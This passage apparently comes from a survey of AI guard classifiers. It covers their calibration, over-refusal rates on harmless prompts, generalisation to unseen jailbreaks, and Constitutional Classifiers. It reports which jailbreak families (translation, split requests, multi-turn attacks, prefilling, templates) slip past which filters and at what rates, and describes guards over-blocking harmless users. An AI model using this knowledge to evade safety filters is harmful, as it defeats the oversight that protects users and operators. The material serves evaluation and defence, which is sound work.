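Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that need no retraining. One of them, temperature scaling, divides both label scores by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, an unsafe probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Researchers choose T using labelled examples. This makes the probabilities better match how often prompts are actually unsafe, but it leaves their order unchanged, so it can't improve the trade-off between missed attacks and blocked harmless requests.

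Contextual calibration corrects a guard's bias by dividing each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label on a blank prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 90.5 per cent chance of being safe, so the two labels' corrected scores are equal when the original unsafe score is 0.095. With two labels, the method therefore has the same effect on decisions as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.095.

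Batch calibration replaces the blank prompt with the average over a batch of unlabelled prompts, which in effect uses the average unsafe score as the threshold. This is a poor choice when nearly all prompts are of one kind. If ordinary traffic has an average score of 0.02, the system would block every prompt that scores above 0.02.

The table gives the ECE on prompts, in per cent.

| Guard and prompts | No correction | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
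|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, ordinary benchmarks | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 2, jailbreaks | 59.6 | 57.6 | 35.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, ordinary benchmarks | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, jailbreaks | 46.2 | 44.5 | 36.3 | 50.7 |
| WildGuard, ordinary benchmarks | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard, jailbreaks | 34.9 | 34.3 | 26.2 | 38.6 |

Contextual calibration helped most on jailbreak prompts, probably because a lower threshold catches attacks the guard had missed. But it made WildGuard much worse on ordinary prompts, and it raised Llama Guard 3's average error on answers from 24.0 to 30.6 per cent. Temperature scaling worked better on answers, reducing Llama Guard 3's error on answers to jailbreaks from 20.8 to 8.8 per cent. It also worked better when tuned on suitable examples. On one set of prompts, choosing the temperature on 100 similar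 prompts reduced Llama Guard 3's error from 20.5 to 16.4 per cent, whereas choosing it on XSTest barely changed the error.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to give paraphrases of a text similar scores reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) by 35 to 40 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter version still had an error of about 23 per cent on one benchmark.

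Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, changed what the guard predicts. Their LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once under the label "unsafe" and once under "safe":

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe". The guard has to account for the whole text, which should make it less likely to react to a single alarming phrase. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.8 per cent, compared with 13.8 per cent for Qwen3Guard, a leading guard from Alibaba.

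### Why a threshold set on ordinary traffic can fail

To flag at most 0.5 per cent of harmless requests, an operator can set the threshold at the score that only 0.5 per cent of those in ordinary traffic exceed. Suppose this threshold is 0.8 and known jailbreaks score about 0.95. If a new jailbreak template lowers the scores of the same harmful requests to 0.6, they all fall below the threshold and pass, even though the guard may still score them higher than almost every harmless request.

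Ordinary monitoring would probably not reveal the problem. In the earlier example, the number of blocked requests would fall from 5,095 to 5,000, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. Rapid Response's rule of keeping the refusal rate constant after each update has the same limit, because it controls how often harmless users are refused, not the share of attacks caught.

The threshold for requesting a second check can fail in the same way. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a guard that decides a case itself if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. The researchers tuned the threshold so that the guard would decide 80 per cent of cases. Without calibration training, it decided only 34 to 42 per cent on three new benchmarks, so about three-fifths of cases would have gone to review instead of the planned fifth. Calibration training kept the share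 of automatic decisions substantially higher.

A separate model that checks the guard's verdicts doesn't avoid the problem either. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a guard's verdict was right and tested them on 13 datasets not used in training. The best combination of guard and checking model still had an expected calibration error of 20.6 per cent.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

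Over-refusal benchmarks collect harmless prompts that a guard might wrongly block. XSTest has 250 such prompts and OR-Bench has 80,000. PHTest includes questions such as how to kill a mosquito. Lek and colleagues ran 13 guards on PHTest with a threshold of 0.5, and the table shows results for nine of them. The last column is the average F1 score on six other datasets that mix harmful and harmless text.

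| Guard | PHTest prompts blocked | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 19.7% | 83.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 82.3 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1 |

The guards that block the fewest harmless prompts tend to be worse at recognising harmful text. LLaDA-Guard has the best balance here, but its own developers ran the comparison. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a similar trade-off. Llama Guard 3 8B handled 97.3 per cent of harmless prompts correctly but only 21.8 per cent of harmful ones. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figures were 91.2 and 82.0 per cent. These figures are approximate because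 the paper's prompt counts are not fully consistent.

How often a single guard blocks harmless prompts also varies widely between benchmarks. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard blocked 1.4 per cent of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval and 2.2 per cent of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. In the AlignBeam experiments, adding Llama Guard as a filter raised the refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard subset by more than 20 percentage points. The versions of Llama Guard may differ, but the choice of prompts probably matters more. In their survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues found that SelfDefend, which asks another language model directly whether a prompt is harmful, flagged 22.1 per cent of an OR-Bench sample.

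Even the ranking of guards can reverse from one test to another. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and answers, and found severe over-refusal in the ShieldGemma series, which includes the most permissive guard in the table above. The wording of the guard's instructions may partly explain this. When Young tried seven instruction templates on ShieldGemma 2B, its accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 per cent.

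Researchers can also search for the harmless texts that a guard handles worst. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a guard that blocked 76 to 81 per cent of harmless prompts selected this way. It also describes an attack in which someone imperceptibly alters ordinary images so that a guard flags them, making the service worse until users switch the guard off.

These rates don't measure the share of all users who would get a refusal. If one harmless request in 100 resembled PHTest, WildGuard's 23 per cent rate would add 2,300 needless refusals per million harmless requests. But people who often ask about dangerous-sounding subjects, such as nurses and security researchers, would get most of them.

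### Refusals from filters and weaker answers from steering

When a filter wrongly blocks a harmless request, the user loses the whole answer. But the refusal is visible, so the user can rephrase the request or complain, and the operator can count refusals. Requests that pass the filter get the target model's normal answer.

Mistakes in steering are harder to see. An over-cautious expert can make the target refuse outright, but it can also push the target towards a guarded opening followed by a shorter or vaguer answer. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would count that answer as helpful. Quality ratings can detect the loss but don't show how it is distributed across answers. The small fall in SafeDecoding's MT-Bench score could mean that every answer became slightly worse or that a few became useless.

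Steering also has no single threshold to adjust. Its closest equivalents are α and the number of steered tokens, plus, in some methods, the level of disagreement that triggers the expert. This makes steering hard to compare with filters. In the AlignBeam experiments, the steered model refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama Guard did, but also fewer harmful ones. A fairer test would raise Llama Guard's threshold until both systems refused the same share of harmless prompts, then compare how many harmful requests each stopped.

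## How well the defences hold against unseen attacks

Published success rates for guard models mostly come from attacks that resemble the training data. DecipherGuard's 94 per cent success rate, for example, was measured on the ten attacks it was trained on. Rapid Response's guard did less well on altered versions of its six attack strategies. Filters do worse in tests on new attack families, and attackers who adapt to a defence have broken many that had seemed strong.

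### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers often pool several collections of prompts and test a classifier by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they split the pool at random into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set. This tests the mildest form of novelty, because the test prompts are new but the training data contains many others from the same collections, often with the same template.

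*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared cross-validation with a stricter test on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. In the stricter test, the classifier is trained on every dataset except one and then tested on the one left out. Fomin repeated this for each dataset, after merging two that shared a system prompt. Slightly under half of the prompts were malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI system reads for its user.

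These classifiers were probes, which are simpler than fine-tuned guards. Llama-3.1-8B reads the prompt, and the probe takes the 4,096 numbers h that the model's last layer produces at the end of the user's message. It then computes

p(malicious) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w holds one weight for each number and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, so the language model itself learns nothing about attacks.

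Fomin reports the area under the curve (AUC, also called AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 across datasets left out of training in turn. In 1,000 random pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt, it would rate the harmless prompt as more likely to be malicious in about four pairs in the first test and 88 in the second. Probes on three other models also did worse on the left-out datasets. The largest fall, from 0.998 to 0.829, was on Qwen-3.5-2B.

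The figure of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and the scores may not share a scale. The best threshold varied widely between probes. Part of the drop may therefore come from scores shifting up or down on a new dataset, while attacks still rank above harmless prompts within that dataset. Such a shift would still be a problem for an operator using one fixed threshold.

The next table shows the probe's accuracy on the six datasets that come with official test prompts. The last two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

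| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy when the dataset is in training | Accuracy when it is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated contexts and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
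| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

For jailbreaks, leaving one of the 18 datasets out of training mostly tests the defence on variants of attacks it has already seen. Several of the datasets contain role-play jailbreaks, for example, so leaving out one still leaves the same trick in the training data. Fomin also left out whole categories of attack, and accuracy on the two datasets that consist of jailbreaks fell only slightly, from 70.8 to 69.8 per cent. But mixed collections such as Qualifire presumably stayed in training, so this wasn't a clean test of a new attack family either.

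### How a classifier learns the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies the source of one of these prompts also identifies its label. For example, every Mosscap prompt includes the same system prompt telling the model to guard the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A probe that recognises this text can classify all 10,000 or so prompts correctly without using what the user wrote. When Mosscap is left out of training, the probe has to recognise the attempts themselves, and it misses about a fifth of them.

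When trained without the Enron emails, the probe errs in the opposite direction and flags 17 per cent of these harmless messages as attacks. Two other datasets include emails that contain malicious instructions, so the probe has probably learned to treat an email as a sign of an attack.

Fomin checked how easily a classifier can tell the datasets apart. Using the same internal numbers, a second probe named the right dataset 89 per cent of the time. A version that used the output of a sparse autoencoder reached 96.6 per cent. (A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list, mostly zeros, in which each entry ideally stands for one recognisable pattern.)

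These patterns also make it possible to look for shortcuts one at a time. If wⱼ is the weight of pattern j in a probe trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, then the pattern's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

A pattern with a retention near 1 keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is left out. One pattern that fired much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones kept only 3 per cent of its weight without the Jayavibhav data, so its apparent link with attacks came almost entirely from that dataset. Of the 50 patterns with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below one-half.

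Switching off these 14 shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 percentage points because other patterns compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the fall in AUC. Seven standard remedies also failed. The best raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 points. Another removed the 16 directions in the model's activations that best separate the datasets. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks.

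Fine-tuned guards may or may not have the same weakness. Fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, which could produce better features or just more effective shortcuts. In Rapid Response, all the harmless training prompts came from WildChat and all the jailbreaks came from elsewhere, so the guard could partly succeed by recognising WildChat. AdaptiveGuard could similarly have relied on prompt length.

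### Guard classifiers on newly written prompts

In November 2025, Young compared the accuracy of fine-tuned guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections with their accuracy on 145 prompts written for the test, which no guard can have seen in training. Every guard in the published comparison was less accurate on the new prompts, by between 6.5 percentage points (Granite Guardian 3.2 5B) and 57.2 points (Qwen3Guard 8B).

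About 38 per cent of the public prompts are harmless, compared with about 7 per cent of the new ones. A guard that passes almost everything gets the harmless prompts right, so it will look much better on the public set even if it recognises no attacks. To remove this effect, the last two columns of the table give estimates for harmful prompts alone. These are calculated from Young's published rates and assume that each guard handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

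| Guard | Public prompts, correct | New prompts, correct | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 85% | about 38% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 48% |

Llama Guard's fall of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mixture of prompts, since it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. The falls for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard reflect weaker detection, as both caught far fewer of the new prompts labelled harmful. Young describes Granite Guardian as the guard that generalises best, but it had little room to fall. It caught about half the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly blocked a third of the harmless ones.

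Some of the guards' recorded mistakes may not be mistakes. One printed example from the new set asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, another asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and a third comes from a customer who wants a refund after the return period because a grandmother has died. Young counts guards as mistaken when they let prompts from these groups through, though many people would want them to. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, which shows that they applied the same standard, but that standard may have been stricter than the one the guards' developers had in mind.

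The guards did worst on requests with a business pretext, such as a penetration test or a report on competitors, and misclassified 97 per cent of them on average. Some were clearly dangerous at face value, including a request for the most effective ways to bypass multi-factor authentication. But a security team might send the same message, and a filter given only the prompt can't verify who sent it.

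Pretexts of this kind are old, and the new set even includes a standard "Do Anything Now" prompt. For guards trained on a broad range of jailbreaks, most of these prompts are variants of familiar attacks and shouldn't count as a new attack family. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the set can't reliably rank guards with similar scores, though sampling error is far too small to explain a 57-point fall.

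Young found that some guards answered the prompt instead of classifying it, a failure that accuracy figures do not show. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6 per cent of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1 per cent. In one case, a prompt asked for a sample of fake news for a journalism class, and Granite Guardian wrote the article. Young counted these cases with an automatic search for long, conversational outputs and checked only a sample by hand. An operator can limit the damage by reading only the probabilities of the two label tokens and never showing anyone the guard's free text, though the label may still be wrong.

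### A detector that fell from a perfect score to zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme result for a detector from the company ProtectAI. The detector had an F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study, some of which probably resembled public attacks, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, part of JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues conclude that the detector had memorised public data and couldn't generalise.

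However, the second set doesn't seem to contain jailbreaks. JailbreakBench supplies 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and researchers add the jailbreaks themselves. The examples Young prints from it are plain requests, such as one to write a defamatory article about a president. ProtectAI's detector is meant to catch attempts to manipulate a model. A plain harmful request isn't such an attempt, so it's not obvious why the detector would flag one.

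Fomin's results support this reading. In that study, what appears to be the same detector caught 73.6 per cent of the jailbreaks and all the attempts to extract a password, but none of the plain harmful requests. It raised false alarms on 4.2 per cent of harmless prompts. A detector that had only memorised its training data would be unlikely to do that well on jailbreaks, unless that data included the jailbreak datasets used in the test. The fall to zero mostly shows the effect of testing a detector on a different task, which is not one of the four grades of novelty.

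Neves and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, but the F1 score of their own detector, GuardNet, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.71. Even 0.71 overstates how well it did, because half of the 200 requests are harmful and a detector that flagged every request would score 0.67. GuardNet caught 85 per cent of the harmful requests but also flagged 53 per cent of the harmless ones.

An early version of GuardNet had an F1 score of 0.46 on a dataset left out of training. The score rose to 0.87 with the same architecture after the developers added data from more sources, covering more languages and attack techniques. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, added only about 0.05 without new data. When the developers later had to remove sources with restrictive licences, the score fell by about 0.16, and longer training recovered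 only 0.02 of that. These are a company's small tests of its own product, but they suggest that the variety of training attacks matters more than regularisation or longer training.

### Nine attacks from five families

Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test of new attack families in their 2025 survey of guardrails, giving several guards the same set of jailbreaks. The target was Llama-3-8B, which is now obsolete. The attacks ranged from templates that users had shared online to conversations planned by several cooperating models. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against the target alone, and what percentage of the attack prompts passed each guard when it checked only the input.

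| Attack | Success against target alone | Passed Prompt Guard | Passed Llama Guard | Passed WildGuard | Passed GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates shared online | 7.8 | 0 | 56.3 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| LLM-Fuzzer (mutated templates) | 49 | 0 | 68 | 0 | 2 |
| GCG | 13 | 8 | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 2 | 42 | 48 | 2 | 1 |
| TAP (rewriting by a model) | 13 | 94 | 46 | 6 | 7 |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 10 | 94 | 84 | 50 | 36 |
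| Requests in Bengali | 4.4 | 100 | 95.2 | 79.7 | 34.9 |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 22.7 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 75.7 | 74 |
| X-Teaming (multi-turn) | 91 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 |

Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, blocked every jailbreak template but almost none of the jailbreak prompts that a model had rewritten in ordinary prose. An operator who tested it only on templates from the internet would have seen no failures.

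Each row's grade depends on the guard. WildGuard's training prompts use tactics from real conversations with chatbots, so the shared templates and their mutations closely resemble them. WildGuard stopped at least 96 per cent of both. It also did well on GCG, AutoDAN and TAP, which leave the harmful request readable in the prompt. Split requests, prompts in Bengali and conversations that escalate slowly are probably new families for WildGuard, and it let through between 50 and 98 per cent of these attacks.

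GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, did better on Bengali and split requests, but it was also among the guards that were slowest and used the most memory. Reasoning didn't help much against multi-turn attacks, which got past it at least 74 per cent of the time, perhaps because no single message in them looks bad enough to block. Filters that also read the target's answers didn't solve the problem either. X-Teaming succeeded 95 per cent of the time when WildGuard read both the prompts and the answers.

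A high pass rate doesn't always lead to many harmful answers. WildGuard let through about 80 per cent of the Bengali requests, but only 4.4 per cent of the requests led to a harmful answer, the same share as without a guard. The target refused most of them or answered too poorly to earn the top harm score of 5, the only score Wang and colleagues counted as a success. The same pass rate would matter much more if the target wrote fluent Bengali.

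### SafeDecoding in later authors' tables

Every jailbreak family is new to SafeDecoding's expert model, so the original tests already used unseen attacks. But SafeDecoding's developers ran those tests, and only on small models. Later papers have used SafeDecoding as a baseline on other target models. The table lists their results, which are attack success rates except for the safety scores.

| New method in the paper | Target | Test | No defence | SafeDecoding |
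|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAligner | Qwen1.5-7B | Safety score, 5 is safest | 1.83 | 2.39 |
| SafeAligner | Phi-3-small | Safety score | 3.15 | 4.02 |
| SafeAligner | Llama-3-8B | Safety score | 4.37 | 4.79 |
| SecDecoding | Qwen2-7B | Average of seven attacks | 68% | 13% |
| SecDecoding | Llama3-8B, uncensored | Average of seven attacks | 63% | 3% |
| SecDecoding | Llama3-70B, uncensored | Average of seven attacks | 90% | 71% |
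| SecDecoding | Qwen2-72B, uncensored | Average of seven attacks | 88% | 79% |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | Vicuna-7B | 10-token prefilling | 68% | 65% |
| SafeThinker | Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 70% | 14% |
| Single neuron | Qwen3-8B | PAIR | 26% | 16% |

Each of these papers introduces a competing method, so its developers stood to benefit from a weak baseline. They could have produced one without dishonesty by spending weeks tuning their own method and then running the older one with its default settings, which Xu and colleagues had examined on Vicuna.

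On Vicuna, the papers on Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding and on the single neuron both report that PAIR succeeded against SafeDecoding 4 per cent of the time, the same rate that Xu and colleagues reported. Both papers' own methods did worse. Researchers have no motive to invent a result that favours a rival method, so this is some of the best evidence for SafeDecoding. Both papers also report that SafeDecoding is weak against prefilling, which is easy to believe given how its expert model was trained.

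Results on small Qwen models are also fairly consistent. In three papers with different judges, PAIR succeeded against SafeDecoding 12 per cent of the time on Qwen2-7B, 14 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and 16 per cent on Qwen3-8B. SafeDecoding helps on these models, though less than it did on Vicuna.

SafeDecoding's poor score on Qwen1.5-7B fits least well with the other results. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the defence left the safety score for AutoDAN practically unchanged, at 1.17 compared with 1.20 without a defence, and made the hand-written templates slightly more dangerous, lowering the score from 3.76 to 3.24. In the SecDecoding paper, Wang and colleagues found that the same defence cut AutoDAN's success rate from 54 per cent to zero on the next generation of the model. The scores of 3.24 and 1.17 also appear in the same columns for a different defence, which adds an example of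 a refusal to the prompt. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the average of 2.39 deserves little weight.

The failures on the two largest models are harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues chose versions without safety training, which puts SafeDecoding at a disadvantage, but SafeDecoding still cut the average attack success rate from 63 to 3 per cent on the uncensored Llama with eight billion parameters. On the 70-billion version, the rate fell only from 90 to 71 per cent, and DeepInception succeeded more often with SafeDecoding (100 per cent) than without it (78 per cent). Perhaps the expert's 36 training queries change a large model's token distribution too little. The larger model's safety training may also have been removed more thoroughly.

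Qwen2-72B could evidently still refuse, since a defence called IA, which has the model analyse the intention behind a prompt before it answers, reduced the average attack success rate to 20 per cent. SafeDecoding reduced it only to 79 per cent. On this model, the DeepInception attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time against SafeDecoding, compared with 28 per cent against SecDecoding. Because SafeDecoding and SecDecoding were applied to the same target, this gap strengthens the suspicion that SafeDecoding's shortlist excludes the refusal openings, though their experts and steering strengths still differ.

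These tables suggest that the choice of target matters more for steering than the novelty of the attack. ReNeLLM, which was equally new to both experts, succeeded against SafeDecoding 2 per cent of the time on Qwen2-7B and 100 per cent of the time on Qwen2-72B. A developer who wants to use the method should therefore repeat the basic tests on the intended target before testing unusual jailbreaks.

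### Attackers who adapt

None of the tests on held-out datasets or newly written prompts included an attacker who was trying to evade the classifier. Fomin points out that a classifier can do well on a held-out dataset and still be easy to evade deliberately. Fomin also cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

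Three attacks in the survey of guardrails, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, also belong in this grade. They revise their prompts in response to feedback, and each guard received different prompts from them, which implies that the attacks ran against the defended system. With GuardReasoner checking the prompts, TAP's success rate fell from 13 to 3 per cent and LLM-Fuzzer's from 49 to 1 per cent, but X-Teaming's barely changed, going from 91 to 92 per cent.

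An adaptive attack isn't necessarily strong. LLM-Fuzzer was limited to 200 queries and reworked templates of a kind that guards recognise well. TAP used Vicuna-13B, an old model, to write its prompts. Surviving such an attack shows that a defence can resist one search method with a limited budget, but a better-equipped attacker may still succeed. A successful attack is more conclusive, because one is enough to show that the defence can fail.

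### Harmful content, surface features or contaminated benchmarks

Guards may stop some unfamiliar attacks and miss others because all jailbreaks for the same purpose share their harmful content. A guard that recognises a request for malware should then catch it whatever prompt surrounds it, as long as the request stays readable. WildGuard's results fit this explanation well, with pass rates of 6 per cent or less when the request is in plain English and 50 per cent or more when it is split, translated or spread over a conversation.

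In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97.4 per cent of plain harmful requests but only 28.9 per cent of jailbreaks. The jailbreak wrapper evidently hides content that the guard detects when it appears on its own. Training on jailbreaks doesn't automatically enable a model to catch plain harmful requests either. When Fomin removed both datasets of plain harmful requests from the probe's training, its accuracy on them fell from 71.1 to 44.6 per cent, although thousands of other attacks remained. In the WildJailbreak experiments, Llama 2 trained on jailbreak prompts alone still let through a third of plain harmful requests. Models seem to learn to recognise plain harmful requests and jailbreaks partly separately.

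A second explanation is that guards react to surface features, such as the stock phrases of a template. This is clearly true of some guards. Prompt Guard stopped every shared template but let through 94 per cent of TAP's prompts, and ProtectAI's detector caught most jailbreaks but no plain harmful requests. Surface features are still a legitimate clue, since a prompt that tells a model to forget all its rules deserves suspicion whatever else it asks. But attackers can easily change these features, and harmless users sometimes write in the same style, which is why models trained only on jailbreaks refused so many harmless prompts that resembled them.

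The third explanation is contamination, meaning that the test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Young suggests that this may explain the fall in Qwen3Guard's accuracy, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. Contamination would produce the guard's high score on public prompts and low score on new ones, but so would new prompts that were harder or had debatable labels, and both seem to be true.

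Two other figures from the same study are evidence against contamination as a general explanation. Averaged over all ten guards, the error rate was 55 to 57 per cent on two public collections of jailbreak prompts, one of them gathered in 2022 and 2023. On JailbreakBench's requests, which are just as public, it was between 9 and 28 per cent, depending on the category. If exposure during training were the main factor, the guards should have done well on both. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the JailbreakBench requests are plainly worded. Contamination may still inflate the scores of individual guards, possibly including Qwen3Guard.

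A cleaner experiment would vary the request and the wrapper separately. Researchers could take a guard with known training data and write new harmful requests, then put each one into a familiar template, an altered template and a wrapper from a new family. They would also put harmless requests into the same three wrappers. If the guard failed on new requests in familiar templates, the likely cause would be that it had memorised prompts. If it failed only when the wrapper changed, it had relied on the wrapper's surface features. If it blocked harmless requests as often as harmful ones, it had not learned to tell them apart, even if its attack success rate was low.

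## Filters in deployed systems and their repair after a new jailbreak

A guard classifier that recognised a dangerous request however it was disguised would not need an example of each new jailbreak. Anthropic published a training method with that aim in 2025 and a successor that uses much less compute in January 2026. Five months later, Anthropic still had to retrain a filter quickly after outside researchers bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

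### Training on forbidden content

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) produce training data using a "constitution", a set of written rules that sort content into forbidden and allowed categories. Their rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry and household products.

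1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Automatic rewriting disguises this material. It translates and paraphrases the texts, puts them into known jailbreak formats, and combines several such changes.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques invents further attacks, including long ones and ones that spread over a conversation.
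4. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and fine-tune two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers.

Rapid Response varies the request inside an observed jailbreak, whereas Sharma and colleagues start from the forbidden content and vary the disguise. They disguise their harmless examples too, so the classifier can't rely on the disguise alone to identify harmful requests. The same remedy worked for WildJailbreak. Sharma and colleagues also found that listing the allowed categories was essential for limiting over-refusal.

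The two approaches overlap, since many of the disguises come from known jailbreaks. A new jailbreak can still get through if it hides the content from the classifier. The filter also covers only the subjects in its rules, so a chemical-weapons filter would pass a fraud request even inside a well-known role-play template. To cover fraud, the developers would add rules, generate new data and retrain the filter.

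### Stopping an answer partway through

The prompt classifier predicts a label, much as Llama Guard does. The answer classifier has an extra output that estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer there. The training loss is

L = λ L_text + Σₜ ℓ(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, pₜ is the estimate after token t, and ℓ penalises estimates that are far from y. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which Sharma and colleagues keep as a stabiliser.

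A system that streams its answers can't take back a decision to stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The answer ends at the second token, even though the third estimate is below the threshold. In use, the decision therefore depends on the highest estimate so far, but training on that alone is unstable because only one token receives a gradient. Sharma and colleagues instead start by training on each token's estimate separately, then shift gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

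### The 2025 results

The best-known figures for Constitutional Classifiers describe two different systems, both of which guarded models that are now obsolete.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the first system, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on the vast majority of requests in a field. About 183 people took an active part. They had to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how it was built and learned which of their submitted answers had counted, so they could adapt their attacks. They submitted 113 reports from an estimated 4,720 hours of work (the lower bound of the 90 per cent confidence interval is 3,242). No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

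One report appeared to show a jailbreak that got past the classifier, but the researchers traced the result to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered. Operators evidently have to test the software around a filter as well as the filter itself.

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for any deployed system. Even a mediocre classifier would stop many attacks if it refused that much traffic.

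The second system used smaller classifiers, more categories of allowed content and new thresholds, and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computation.

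The test included 5,681 attempts using techniques absent from the training data, some of them entirely new, so it was harder than Rapid Response's test on variants. But Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, so the result may somewhat overstate the system's performance. The human testers never targeted this system, so their thousands of hours of attacks aren't evidence that it is robust. Its refusal rate is low partly because its subject is narrow. When the researchers applied the improved method to rules for all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

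### Reading the answer together with the question

Later testing of a similar pair of classifiers found universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four that got the model to answer all eight test questions about weapons with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Finding one took 27 hours on average. The jailbreaks worked partly because the answer classifier wasn't given the prompt, and some answers look harmless without the question.

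Their replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in small batches alongside the prompt. It used 50 per cent more compute than the older pair. To save compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a model about a third the size in front of it, which passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to the larger classifier. In the final version, a linear probe like Fomin's does the first check. The probe uses activations the target has already computed, so it adds almost no compute.

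The table shows each version's results. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Compute, with the older pair as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
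| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
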